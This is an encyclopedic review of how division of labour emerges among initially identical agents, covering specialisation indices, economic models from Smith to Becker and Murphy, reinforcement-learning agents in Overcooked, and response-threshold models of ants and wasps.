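# Conditions that favour emergent division of labour among learning agents

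## What division of labour means and how it is measured

Division of labour is a lasting pattern in which members of a group spend their effort on different tasks. Honeybees tend the brood when young and forage when older. In colonies of the bacterium *Streptomyces coelicolor*, some cells grow and form spores while others make antibiotics. People become bakers or accountants. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* (Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to Plato and Xenophon, and counts division of labour among the foundations of the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms. More recently, computer scientists have observed the same pattern in artificial agents that learn together in one environment. Some teams of agents split the work, while in others every agent ends up doing all of it.

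Division of labour needs little explanation when the members of a group differ in body or talent from the start. It is harder to explain when they start out alike, because the explanation must cover both how they become different and why they stay different.

### Tasks, specialists and roles

A task is a piece of work that the group needs done and that an observer can tell apart from other work. How specialized the agents appear depends on how finely the observer divides the work. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams et al., 2025) studies simulated cooks in the video game Overcooked, who can move, interact with an object or wait. Two cooks could do these in identical proportions while one only puts onions in the pot and the other only serves soup. The study therefore counts seven larger actions, such as picking up an onion or serving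 a soup, and these two cooks would have none of those actions in common.

Specialisation is the degree to which an agent concentrates on a few of the tasks it could perform. A generalist performs all or most of the tasks its group needs. Specialisation is a property of an individual and division of labour is a property of a group, so either can occur without the other. If every worker in a colony only digs, each is a complete specialist, but the colony has no division of labour. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* (Ramesh and Taborsky, 2026) discusses groups whose members take up whatever task the others have left open at that moment, which biologists call spontaneous division of labour. The work in such a group is divided at any given minute, but over a week every member may do every task, so whether the division counts as lasting depends on how long the group is observed.

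A role is a stable pattern of behaviour that distinguishes one agent from its teammates. Roles often differ by task (some meerkats stand sentinel while others look after the young), but they can also differ by where an agent positions itself or whom it follows.

*Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* (Kreider, Janzen and colleagues, 2022) reduces most of the definition to two requirements, that individuals are consistent in the tasks they choose and that they differ from one another. Some biologists also require that natural selection has favoured the cooperation between the individuals. That would exclude a split that arises by accident among animals with no history of living together, and it would make the term awkward to apply to software, so the broader definition is more useful here.

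Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, argues that researchers who study ants and bees should stop using the term "division of labour". She finds little evidence that individual insects stick to a task, and plenty that they change task as the colony's needs change. She also objects that the term draws attention to what is inside the individual, such as its genes or its body size, when the explanation may lie in whom it meets and what it encounters. She prefers "task allocation" for the processes that adjust how much effort a colony puts into each task. Jeanne (2016), in *Division of labor is not a process or a misleading concept*, replied that the term does not name a process. Jeanne seems right about this, since one can describe a pattern without taking any view of its cause. But his reply does not answer Gordon's empirical objection, because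 researchers still have to measure whether a split persists.

### Emergent and assigned division of labour

Division of labour is emergent when it arises from learning, selection or interaction, with no designer or manager assigning the tasks. It is assigned when, for example, a factory manager tells each worker where to stand on the line. Many people have the assigned kind in mind when they hear the phrase. According to the encyclopedia entry *Division of Labor*, since Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) the phrase has come to refer to dividing tasks within an industrial process.

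The model of Kreider and colleagues is a clear example of division of labour. It contains 100 simulated animals, identical at the start, which either forage or do other work, all classed as nursing. Each tends to go foraging when its nutrition falls below a threshold, which is the same for all. If returning foragers keep all their food, every animal alternates between the two activities. If a returning forager gives half its food to a nursing animal, the receiver can put off its next trip, while the giver is soon hungry again and goes back out. The group then splits into foragers and nurses, though no animal has learned anything and no rule assigns roles.

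Real groups can be harder to classify as emergent or assigned. Taborsky and colleagues write that division of labour typically begins from the bottom up in the early stages of social life, and that dominance, manipulation and enforcement may shape it strongly later. They add that in human societies, social norms and power matter alongside efficiency. A designer can also influence the outcome without assigning tasks, for example by building a kitchen so narrow that only one cook at a time can reach the pot. The split is still emergent if the cooks work out for themselves who goes to the pot, even though the designer made it likely.

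### Learning, evolution and prices

Researchers have mostly studied three processes under this heading. The first is individual learning, in which an agent tries tasks and does more of those that it gets better at or that bring it reward. This happens within one lifetime, and what the agent learns depends on what its companions are doing at the time.

Evolution works over generations, and no individual has to learn or even perceive anything about the group's needs. Groups or individuals whose inherited dispositions lead to a better division of work leave more descendants, so those dispositions become common.

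When prices guide the division of labour, people choose their own trades. A baker compares what an hour of baking would earn with what an hour in another trade would earn, and buys the goods they don't make. If too few people bake, bread becomes more expensive and baking more attractive. The baker learns of a shortage among strangers from the price, and can respond to it without caring about their welfare.

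These processes can lead to similar-looking end points. In *A colony-level optimization model provides a potential mechanism*, a theoretical study of ants, the colony reaches equilibrium when an extra ant would add the same amount to its productivity at any task. The same condition appears in the economic theory of markets. But ants have no prices, and the model assumes that what matters is the whole colony's productivity, whereas a baker in a market looks after the baker's own income. Selection is also slower, taking generations, while a price can move people into a trade within months.

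A finding about one process need not hold for another, as a model in *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour* (Netz, Fawcett and colleagues, 2025) shows. The model simulates groups with an average of 5, 10 or 33 members. Individuals gain competence at the task they perform and gradually lose it at the others. They choose tasks by weighing their own competence against the group's shortage of each kind of work, and a number between 0 and 1, called responsiveness, sets how much the shortage counts. When responsiveness is fixed, members of larger groups generally have less need to switch tasks, because deaths and new arrivals upset the balance of work less. Netz and colleagues also looked for the level of responsiveness that would serve the group best if an uneven spread of work carried a penalty. This level was generally higher for larger groups, which made their members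 readier to switch. Members of large groups still switched less often, because the need arose less often. Someone who looked only at the disposition that selection favours would therefore expect workers in large groups to be more flexible, although they would appear more specialised when observed over their lifetimes.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Much of the evidence on artificial agents comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the numerical weights of that network, over a great many attempts, so that actions which tend to lead to reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the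 expected return,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) several agents train in a common environment, so each of them faces companions whose behaviour keeps changing. In the set-up of Mieczkowski and colleagues all agents receive the same reward, and each adjusts its own policy to raise its own return. The reward depends on what the team gets done and contains no instruction about who should do it. In these terms a generalist's policy gives every action some probability in at least one state, while a specialist's policy gives zero probability, in every state, to the actions outside its own subset.

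### Two measures of the split

In *Quantifying division of labor*, Gorelick and Bertram (2007) reviewed fourteen indices from fields including sociology and landscape ecology. They argued for indices calculated from a full table of individuals against tasks, because only such a table captures how all individuals interact with all tasks. Two measures of this kind recur in the experiments.

Normalised mutual entropy, which Gorelick, Bertram and two colleagues introduced in 2004, is an index of how much knowing who acted tells us about which task was done. Take one act at random from everything the group did. Let $X$ be the agent that performed it and $Y$ the task. The entropy

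$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

is the uncertainty, in bits, about which agent it was. It is zero if one agent does all the work and $\log_2 N$ if $N$ agents do equal amounts. $H(Y)$ is the same quantity for tasks, and $H(X,Y)$ for pairs of agent and task. The mutual entropy, also called mutual information, is the uncertainty about the task that disappears once we know the agent:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

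Ramesh and Taborsky, who use the index on cichlid fish, divide by the geometric mean of the two entropies to bring it between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{NME} = \frac{I(X,Y)}{\sqrt{H(X)\,H(Y)}}.$$

If only one task was performed, or one class of fish did all the work, the index is undefined because its denominator is zero. These cases have to be excluded from the data, even though a group in which one member does everything is an interesting outcome.

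The Jensen–Shannon divergence starts from each agent's habits. Let $P_i(a)$ be the share of agent $i$'s acts that are of type $a$, and let $M$ be the average of these distributions over all $N$ agents. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_1,\dots,P_N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\|\,M), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}.$$

The second expression, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. Identical agents score 0, and two agents that have no actions in common score 1.

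Suppose that two agents perform ten acts each. Ann does task A eight times and task B twice, and Ben does A twice and B eight times. Each agent accounts for half of the acts and so does each task, so $H(X) = H(Y) = 1$ bit. The four combinations have shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which gives $H(X,Y) \approx 1.72$. The mutual entropy is therefore $2 - 1.72 \approx 0.28$, and dividing by 1 leaves it there. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence the average distribution is half and half, and each agent lies

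$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.28$$

away from it. Had Ann done only A and Ben only B, both measures would have given 1.

The score is far from linear in the share of time agents spend on a favourite task. A split of 6/4 against 4/6 scores only 0.03, agents that spend four fifths of their time on a favourite task score 0.28, and a split of 9/1 against 1/9 scores 0.53.

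The two measures agree here because the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the mutual entropy that would result if all agents did equal amounts of work. They can differ when workloads are unequal. If Ben performs 100 acts in the same proportions as before, 20 of A and 80 of B, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at 0.28 because his split between the tasks has not changed. Normalised mutual entropy drops to about 0.16 because he now does most of both tasks.

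Both formulas also ignore the order of the acts. An agent that alternates between A and B all day scores the same as one that does A all morning and B all afternoon. $D$, the simplest of four metrics that Kreider and colleagues calculated, does depend on order. It compares how often individuals repeat their previous task with how often they would by chance. In their model, $D$ would be 1 if nobody ever changed task. It is −1 without food sharing, where individuals strictly alternate, and about 0.6 with equal sharing.

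### Comparing groups of different size

Mutual entropy cannot exceed the entropy of the tasks, which is at most 1 bit when there are two tasks, however many workers there are. But the entropy of individuals grows with group size, and for sixteen equally active workers it is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. An index that divides mutual entropy by the entropy of individuals therefore cannot rise above 1/4 in such a group, even if each worker does only one task. For two equally active workers, the maximum is 1. A researcher who compared the two groups with this index could conclude that the larger one is less specialised when both are fully specialised.

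The severity of the problem depends on the denominator. The maximum values below assume perfect specialists that are equally active, and two tasks that each take half of the work.

| Equally active workers | Divide by entropy of individuals | Divide by geometric mean | Divide by entropy of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 1 |

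Papers report different versions of the index, and some report several. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasps, gives one index for how well the individual predicts the task, another for how well the task predicts the individual, and a total.

The maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence, by contrast, rises with the number of agents. It equals $\log_2 N$ when $N$ agents have no action in common, so four such agents score 2. Mieczkowski and colleagues state that complete separation gives a value of 1 for any number of agents. Under their formula this is true only for two agents, but their experiments used two, so their results are unaffected.

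Dividing by the entropy of tasks removes the ceiling, but the index is still unreliable when data are sparse. If sixteen workers are observed for one act each, knowing the worker tells you the task with certainty, so the index is 1 even if they all chose at random. Larger groups often yield fewer observations per worker, and the error then makes them look more specialised. *Predictability and variability of association patterns in sooty mangabeys*, a study of which monkeys associate with each other, reports simulations in which a distance based on the Jensen–Shannon measure also shifted with group size and data density. One remedy is to subtract the mutual information that random labels would produce. *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) describes this correction, by Vinh and colleagues, and tries to improve on it. A simpler remedy is to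 shuffle the tasks among the workers many times and see how high the index gets by chance.

### The conditions in play

Explanations of why agents that start out alike divide their work, or fail to, turn on a fairly short list of conditions:

- **Group size:** how many agents there are to do the work.
- **Switching cost:** the time, energy or output that an agent loses when it moves from one task to another.
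- **Returns to practice:** how much an agent improves at a task by performing it, which economists call learning by doing.
- **Task demand:** how much of each task the group needs done in a given period, and how steady that need is.
- **Extent of the market:** the volume of demand that a producer can reach through exchange.
- **Coordination cost:** the effort that goes into communicating, matching and combining the work of different agents.
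- **Structure of task and reward:** whether agents can each carry out the whole task in parallel, and whether a team earns more when its members differ.
- **Shared or separate networks:** whether one set of neural-network weights controls all the agents or each has its own.

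## The economic case from practice, exchange and coordination costs

Economists in the tradition of Adam Smith assume that people start out more or less alike. Suppose that the more hours a person spends on a trade, the more they produce per hour. Two people who each do one job will then produce more in total than two who each do both. A baker and a shoemaker still need each other's goods, so they trade, and each ends up with more bread and more shoes than either could have made alone. On this account, people become different by specialising, and the skills they acquire give them a reason to continue.

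Yang and Ng (1998), in *Specialization and Division of Labor*, a survey of the economic literature, credit Smith with the idea that specialists differ in productivity because they have specialised. Economists call this endogenous comparative advantage. In 1817, David Ricardo started instead from differences that exist before anyone chooses a trade, and Yang and Ng complain that textbooks formally model only his version. Of the two, only Smith's applies to agents that are identical at the outset, because Ricardo's requires existing differences.

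### Smith's three gains

In *Wealth of Nations*, Smith used the example of pin-making. An untrained worker could hardly make one pin a day, and certainly not twenty. In the workshops of his time, one man drew out the wire, another straightened it, another cut it, and so on, and ten men working this way made more than 48,000 pins a day.

Smith gave three reasons for the gain from dividing labour. A worker who performs one operation all day gets quicker at it. Workers also save the time they would lose in putting down one set of tools and settling to another job. Finally, he thought that people who repeat the same simple operation come to see how a machine could do it. Yang and Ng find all three gains described by writers before Smith, including the clergyman and economist Josiah Tucker.

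Saving time on switching is a weaker reason for a lasting division of labour than gaining skill through practice. Someone who alternates monthly between baking and shoemaking loses hardly any time to switching, yet is a generalist over the year and gets only half as much practice at each trade as a full-time baker or shoemaker. Taborsky and colleagues name experience and smaller losses from switching as the likely first benefits of specialisation in animals too, so it matters a good deal which of the two is responsible for the division.

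The economist Allyn Young thought that Smith had missed the main point about machinery. He argued in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928) that dividing the work turns one complicated process into a series of simple ones, some of which machines can take over. This doesn't depend on an inventive workman. Yang and Ng also cite John Rae, who in 1834 considered saving time a smaller gain than keeping tools and materials in use, which specialists do. A person with five trades needs five sets of tools, and four of them lie idle at any moment.

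### The extent of the market

A full-time baker needs enough customers to take a full day's bread. Smith concluded that the extent of the market limits the division of labour, and he thought that a market's reach depended largely on the efficiency of transport. In his example, Scottish Highlanders had to do their own baking and brewing. He also recognised that farm work changes with the seasons, which makes it expensive to keep a specialist for each job, and he used this to explain why productivity differed between farming and manufacturing.

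Young extended the argument from workers to tools and whole industries. It would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive one nail, or to fit out a factory with special presses and conveyors to build a hundred cars. Henry Ford's methods made sense only because he sold cars in enormous numbers. Economists use the term roundabout production for putting labour first into equipment, which then helps to make the goods. The number of nails also determines whether it is worth building special machines to make hammers. By Young's time, the early printers' trade had split into separate industries for wood pulp, paper, ink, type metal and type.

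Young then argued that a market's size depends on buying power, and that people can only buy as much as they produce. Specialisation raises output, so it enlarges the market that limits it. As Young put it, "the division of labour depends in large part upon the division of labour". He believed that this loop could keep an economy growing even with a constant population and no new science, though slowly, because people have to learn new trades and accumulate capital. The loop also makes the theory harder to test, because a correlation between market size and specialisation doesn't show which caused the other.

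Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, took up a difficulty that Young had not addressed. If a larger output always permits a finer division of labour and therefore lower costs, the biggest firm in any industry should be able to undercut its rivals until none remain, yet many industries are competitive. Stigler treated a firm as a set of functions, such as storing materials, making parts and selling the product, each with its own costs. As output grows, the cost per unit falls for some functions and rises for others, and the rising costs keep the firm from taking over its industry.

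In Stigler's theory, each firm in a small industry has to perform for itself even the functions that get cheaper with volume, because there is too little demand for any one of them to support a specialist. Once the industry has grown enough, a new firm can take over such a function for all the others. It starts as a monopolist, but it can't charge more than it would cost its customers to do the job themselves. American cotton mills, for instance, at first built their machines in their own workshops. Machine-building later became a separate industry, whose firms gradually dropped sidelines such as locomotives and machine tools. When the market for cotton machinery declined in the 1920s, these firms took on new products, including oil burners and refrigerators. The theory therefore also covers specialists becoming generalists again when demand shrinks.

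His broader figures are only suggestive. The share of American multi-plant manufacturers in which one plant supplied another fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937. But he acknowledged that multi-plant companies had probably grown over that period, so integrated firms may still have produced a larger share of output.

*The Division of Labour and Increasing Returns to Scale* argues that whether Smith's theorem holds depends on how scale affects economies of scope, the savings from carrying out several activities together. For example, a baker who also brews might save money by using the same yeast and fuel for both. If the saving is as large at high volume as at low, a bigger market gives the baker little reason to stop brewing.

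### Skill as an investment

The argument so far depends on increasing returns to the time a person spends on one activity. Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, traced these returns to the fixed cost of learning. A surgeon's training costs the same whether she operates daily or once a month, so the more she uses it, the less it costs per operation. Suppose two trades each take a year to learn. Two people spend four years in total on training if each learns both trades, but two years if each learns a different one. Yang and Ng point out that Charles Babbage had described this saving in 1832.

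Rosen's argument rests on fixed learning costs, so it holds even if nobody improves with practice. Training everybody in surgery would be wasteful even if surgeons left medical school fully competent and never got any better. Learning by doing also favours specialists, but an experiment that removed one of these effects could leave the other in place.

Yang and Borland (1991), in *A Microeconomic Mechanism for Economic Growth*, turned Smith's and Young's account of the division of labour into a dynamic model. The agents start out identical, get better at tasks by doing them, and incur costs when they trade. As they gain skill, the division of labour deepens and they depend more on trade. Growth and market expansion continue only if two key parameters are neither too small nor too large, so learning by doing doesn't guarantee specialisation in the model.

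### Two goods and a cost of exchange

A much simpler model, without growth, can show when specialising is worthwhile. Each agent divides one unit of time between two goods. Time $t$ spent on a good yields $t^a$ units of it. The agent's utility is the square root of the product of the two amounts it consumes, so it needs some of both. When $a = 1$, output is proportional to time. When $a > 1$, doubling the time more than doubles the output, whether because of practice, less switching or a fixed learning time. An agent loses a fraction $k$ of whatever it buys, for example through transport or spoilage.

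A self-sufficient agent does best by splitting its time equally, and gets

$$U_{\text{alone}} = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac12\right)^a\left(\tfrac12\right)^a} = 2^{-a}.$$

Now let one agent make only the first good and another only the second. Each produces one unit. Their positions are symmetrical, so they swap one for one: each keeps half a unit, sends off the other half, and receives $(1-k)/2$ of the other good. This gives

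$$U_{\text{trade}} = \sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1-k}{2}} = \tfrac12\sqrt{1-k}.$$

Specialising pays if $U_{\text{trade}} > U_{\text{alone}}$, that is, if

$$k < 1 - 4^{\,1-a}.$$

For $a = 1.2$ the threshold is a loss of 24%. If nothing were lost in exchange, a specialist would consume 0.5 units of each good, about 15% more than the 0.435 a self-sufficient agent gets. For $a = 1.5$, specialising is better up to a loss of 50%. For $a = 1$ it has no advantage, even with no loss. With ten goods instead of two and $a = 1.2$, complete specialisation beats complete self-sufficiency until the loss reaches about 40%.

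Yang and Ng explain why economists were slow to formalise the choice to specialise. Economists usually look for the point at which a small change stops being worthwhile. But a specialist is at a corner solution, meaning that some activities get no time, and finding the best corner requires comparing whole plans.

Even in this model, a small move towards specialisation can lower an agent's utility when complete specialisation would raise it. With $a = 1.2$ and a loss of 10%, complete specialisation is clearly better than an equal split. But an agent that moves from an equal split to 60/40 and sells some of the extra output sees its utility fall slightly, from 0.435 to 0.432. At 75/25 its utility is roughly what it was at the equal split, at 90/10 it is 0.451, and with complete specialisation it is 0.474. These figures assume that a partner makes the opposite change at the same time. An agent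 that specialises completely without a trading partner has none of the other good, so its utility is zero.

### Why coordination may bind before the market does

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, think that the cost of coordinating specialists, rather than the extent of the market, usually limits how far people specialise. They point out that large cities have many paediatricians with much the same skills, and that publishers there can choose among many similar copy editors. If the extent of the market were the only limit, everyone in a city of a million people should have a different job.

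A paediatrician who treated only one disease would know more about it. But parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several of these specialists, who would then have to consult one another. Likewise, a historian who studied only a few years would need constant help from experts on the years before and after.

Some coordination costs come from conflicts of interest. A member of a large team gets a small share of what the team earns, so has more reason to shirk. Specialists whose work is indispensable can hold out for a bigger share. Other costs would arise even if everyone wanted the same thing, because messages get lost and one missing part can stop production. All these costs tend to grow with the number of specialists.

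The workers in Becker and Murphy's model start out identical. Becker and Murphy accept that people have inborn differences, but consider the differences produced by specialising far more important. The product requires a range of tasks, and total output equals the output of the task the team does least. A team of $n$ workers divides the range into $n$ equal parts. For each task, a worker spends some time acquiring skill and the rest using it. If productivity per hour is proportional to learning time to the power $\theta$, the worker produces most by spending a share $\theta/(1+\theta)$ of the time learning, and output is then proportional to total time to the power $1+\theta$. This is the $t^a$ of the two-good model, with $a = 1+\theta$, but here it follows from a decision about how much to learn.

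A member of a team of $n$ can give each task $n$ times as much time as someone who does everything. Output per head is then proportional to $n^\theta$. After subtracting a coordination cost per head, the team earns

$$y(n) = B\,n^{\theta} - \lambda\, n^{\beta}, \qquad n^* = \left(\frac{\theta B}{\beta\lambda}\right)^{1/(\beta-\theta)}.$$

Here $B$ stands for technology and general knowledge, $\lambda$ for the level of coordination costs and $\beta$ for how fast they rise with team size. The team size $n^*$, at which income per head is highest, exists if $\beta > \theta$. With $B = 1$, $\theta = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$, the benefit per head is $n^{0.5}$ and the cost is $0.05n$:

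| Specialities in the team | Benefit per head | Coordination cost per head | Net income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 5.48 | 1.50 | 3.98 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 200 | 14.14 | 10.00 | 4.14 |
| 400 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0.00 |

The optimum is 100 specialities. A market of 30 people is too small to reach it. An extra member would still add more than the coordination cost, so market size limits the division of labour there, as Smith thought. A market of 1,000 people does best with ten teams of 100, which gives each speciality ten practitioners, as with the paediatricians. Further population growth adds teams but doesn't divide the work more finely.

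Either halving the coordination cost or doubling $B$ raises the optimum from 100 specialities to 400. The number of specialities then rises to 400 in the market of 1,000 but stays at 30 in the market of 30. Becker and Murphy use this part of the model to explain the growth of specialisation over recent centuries. They attribute that growth mainly to increasing knowledge and lower coordination costs, and less to the larger markets that came with cheaper transport.

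Income is not very sensitive to team size near the optimum. A team with 50 specialities earns 91% of the maximum, and one with 200 earns 83%. Even if the model were exactly right, real teams could therefore be far from the ideal size without losing much income.

Becker and Murphy also question Smith's own example, the pin factory. Several factories made pins in Smith's England, and pins were cheap to transport, so the factories could have merged if a larger scale would have allowed a finer division of labour. Perhaps they stayed separate because coordinating a bigger workforce would have cost more than it gained. Becker and Murphy also find Stigler's explanation of why firms keep functions with falling costs in-house inadequate, because a firm could be the sole supplier of one function while competing with others in the rest.

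But Becker and Murphy concede that either market size or coordination costs can often explain the same facts. The pin factories may have made pins of different quality or served separate local markets, and apparently identical paediatricians may differ in ways that matter to patients. Cities have larger markets than small towns, but specialists are also easier to coordinate there. Coordination costs are a persuasive explanation of why specialisation stops short of one job per person. Showing that they usually limit specialisation before market size does would require data in which the two vary separately, and Becker and Murphy support this claim mostly with examples.

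### Learning agents in place of workers

If the argument carries over to artificial agents, they should remain generalists, whatever their number, when extra time on a task brings no increasing returns. When returns do increase, the number of specialities should grow with the size of the group up to some limit, after which further growth should add more agents to each speciality. Easier communication should raise that limit. Chance should determine which agent ends up with which task, since any of them could have learned any of the tasks.

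For specialisation to be worthwhile, a specialist has to benefit from what the others produce. People arrange this through exchange. In many experiments with artificial agents, a shared reward has the same effect. For example, a simulated cook who only fetches onions gains as much from each soup as the one who serves it. A shared reward also removes the motive to hold out for a bigger share, but agents can still misunderstand each other, and handing over an onion still takes time. Agents that are rewarded only for their own deliveries and cannot trade lack this reason to specialise.

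The other requirement, that skills improve with use, usually holds for people. A human cook who chops onions all day gets faster. But if a simulation lets a cook pick up only one onion per step, a cook that has mastered the movement cannot get any faster, and $a$ is 1 for that task. Practice helps during training, but only while there is something left to learn. After that, increasing returns would have to come from another source, such as the walking time a cook saves by staying at one station.

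Even where specialising would make agents better off, they still have to learn to do it. Becker and Murphy assume that actual teams are efficient, which they consider a good approximation where markets are competitive. Reinforcement learning, however, usually changes behaviour in small steps. In the two-good model with a 10% loss, small steps away from an equal split make both agents worse off. Each would be 9% better off as a specialist, but they could stay generalists indefinitely unless exploration happened to take them both past the 75/25 split in opposite directions.

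## The self-organisation case from social insects

In the economic account, people specialise because two specialists produce more than two generalists. Many biologists who study ants, bees and wasps think a group can divide its work even without that gain. Each worker responds to the unmet needs it comes across, such as hungry larvae or a dirty nest, and some workers respond sooner than others. Those workers do the job before it becomes urgent enough to draw in the rest, so the rest stay free for other work. This would happen even if every worker were equally good at every job.

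In this kind of explanation, an ant doesn't have to know what its nestmates are doing or what it could achieve in another occupation. *Division of labor and the evolution of task sharing in queen associations* (Helms Cahan and Fewell, 2004) describes work suggesting that division of labour can appear in newly formed groups that have no adaptations for it. The explanation would also make sense of the finding in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant* (Dornhaus, 2008) that specialised ants were no more efficient at their task than others.

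### Fixed thresholds

The standard model uses response thresholds. A response threshold is the strength of a task's stimulus at which an individual becomes likely to take up the task. The stimulus might be the hunger signals of larvae or the temperature of the nest. In the version that Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz developed, each individual keeps the same thresholds throughout. An idle ant with threshold $\theta$ that meets a stimulus of strength $s$ takes up the task with probability

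$$T_\theta(s) = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\theta^2}.$$

An ant responds with probability one half when the stimulus equals its threshold. Suppose the stimulus is 4 and two ants have thresholds of 2 and 8. The first responds with probability $16/(16+4) = 0.8$ and the second with probability $16/(16+64) = 0.2$, so the ant with the lower threshold is four times as likely to start work.

The stimulus also changes. It grows at a rate $\delta$ as demand builds up, and it falls in proportion to the share of the colony at work on the task:

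$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \delta - \alpha\,\frac{\text{number of ants at work on the task}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the size of the colony and $\alpha$ measures how effective the work is. The stimulus stops changing when the share at work is $\delta/\alpha$. If $\delta = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$, a third of the colony has to be at work on the task at any time. When fewer are working, the stimulus climbs until more of them join in.

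This feedback makes the colony flexible even though no ant's threshold changes. If the ant with threshold 2 is removed, the work stops and the stimulus rises. When the stimulus reaches 8, the remaining ant responds with probability 0.5, and at 16 it responds with probability 0.8. If the first ant returns, the stimulus falls until the other ant again rarely does the task. Bonabeau and colleagues showed that the model could account for observations that the biologist E. O. Wilson published in 1984.

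*Ants in a Labyrinth*, a study that applies statistical physics to ant colonies, cites good evidence that such thresholds exist in ants, bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and termites, and notes that individual differences in threshold have genetic, hormonal and developmental components. It also notes a lack of direct evidence that colonies do better when their members' thresholds vary widely. The model gives no reason to expect that they would, because in the model a colony whose members all do some of every task gets exactly as much done as one whose members specialise.

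Fixed thresholds don't fully explain division of labour among agents that start out alike, though. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* points out that the original model assumed two groups of individuals from the start. That model shows how a difference in disposition becomes a division of labour, but not where the difference comes from. If all the thresholds were equal, it would be random who was working at a given moment, and no individual would keep to a task for long.

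### Thresholds that change with practice

Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, removed the need for a difference at the start. In their model, an ant's threshold for a task falls while it performs the task and rises while it doesn't. If it spends a share $x$ of its time on the task, the threshold changes at the rate

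$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = (1-x)\,\varphi - x\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the rate of learning and $\varphi$ the rate of forgetting. The threshold can't leave a fixed range, in their simulations from 1 to 1,000. Learning here means becoming readier to do the task. The effectiveness $\alpha$ is the same for a novice and a veteran, although Theraulaz and colleagues acknowledge that real insects may get better with experience.

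A small example shows why an accidental difference grows. Two ants both have a threshold of 500, and the stimulus is 500, so each has an even chance of responding. One happens to take up the task and works for 20 units of time while the other doesn't. With a learning rate of 10 and a forgetting rate of 1, their thresholds are now 300 and 520. At the old stimulus, they would respond with probabilities of about 0.74 and 0.48. But the first ant's work has also reduced the stimulus, and that widens the gap in relative terms:

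| Stimulus | Ant that worked (threshold 300) | Ant that did not (threshold 520) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.8 |

The ant that starts first becomes more responsive, and its work removes the stimulus that might have drawn in its companion. The companion gets less practice, and its threshold drifts upwards. Meanwhile, the stimulus for the colony's other task has been rising. The companion is free to respond to it while the first ant is busy, so the same process can start there with the two ants' positions reversed.

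Theraulaz and colleagues simulated five ants and two tasks, with every threshold starting at 500. Three ants ended up spending about 55% of their time on the first task and 5% on the second. The other two spent about 80% on the second task and 5% on the first. On average, the ants spent 35% of their time on each task, close to the third that demand required. The first group was less busy because it split the same amount of work among three ants instead of two. At these rates of learning and forgetting, a threshold falls if the ant spends more than one eleventh (about 9%) of its time on the task, and rises otherwise. Each ant spent far more than that on its main task and less on the other, so the split maintained itself.

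Division of labour doesn't always arise. In simulations of 100 ants, Theraulaz and colleagues raised the forgetting rate while lowering the learning rate, keeping their sum at 11. When the forgetting rate was below 0.4, every ant became a generalist, highly responsive to both tasks. Above 2, the ants forgot too quickly for any to specialise. The ants came to differ only at rates between these two values. They also all remained responsive to both tasks when they stayed with a task for more than about 25 time units on average before giving up.

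Some evidence already supported the idea that behaviour shapes disposition. Theraulaz and colleagues cite experiments in which young honeybees forced to forage early developed brains resembling those of normal, older foragers. They also cite the wasp *Polistes dominulus*, in which a clear division of labour appears within a few days among individuals that show no differences at first. Neither observation rules out other causes.

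They therefore proposed a sharper test, in which they would remove the specialists in one task from the colony and return them later. If thresholds are fixed, the colony should return to its former state however long the specialists were away. If thresholds change with practice, a long enough absence should have a permanent effect. In their simulation, they removed the 50 specialists in one task from a colony of 100. The remaining ants began to take over the task once the absence exceeded 1,700 time units. When it exceeded 3,700, the replacements tended to keep the task even after the old specialists had come back. Because replacement can also occur with fixed thresholds, the test depends on whether the replacements keep the task after the specialists return.

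The most telling case would be older workers that return to a job normally done by young ones and then stay in it, because ageing can't explain that. Tanaka, Hojo and Shimoji (2022), in *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance*, found something very similar in a queenless ant of the genus *Diacamma*. When they formed colonies only from foragers, some foragers went back to nursing and very rarely returned to foraging. But nurses that had to forage readily returned to nursing once they were in a balanced colony. The reinforced-threshold model predicts the lasting change in the foragers but not the difference between the two groups, because it uses the same rates of learning and forgetting for every task. Either those rates differ between tasks, or something besides practice makes nursing the easier role to return to.

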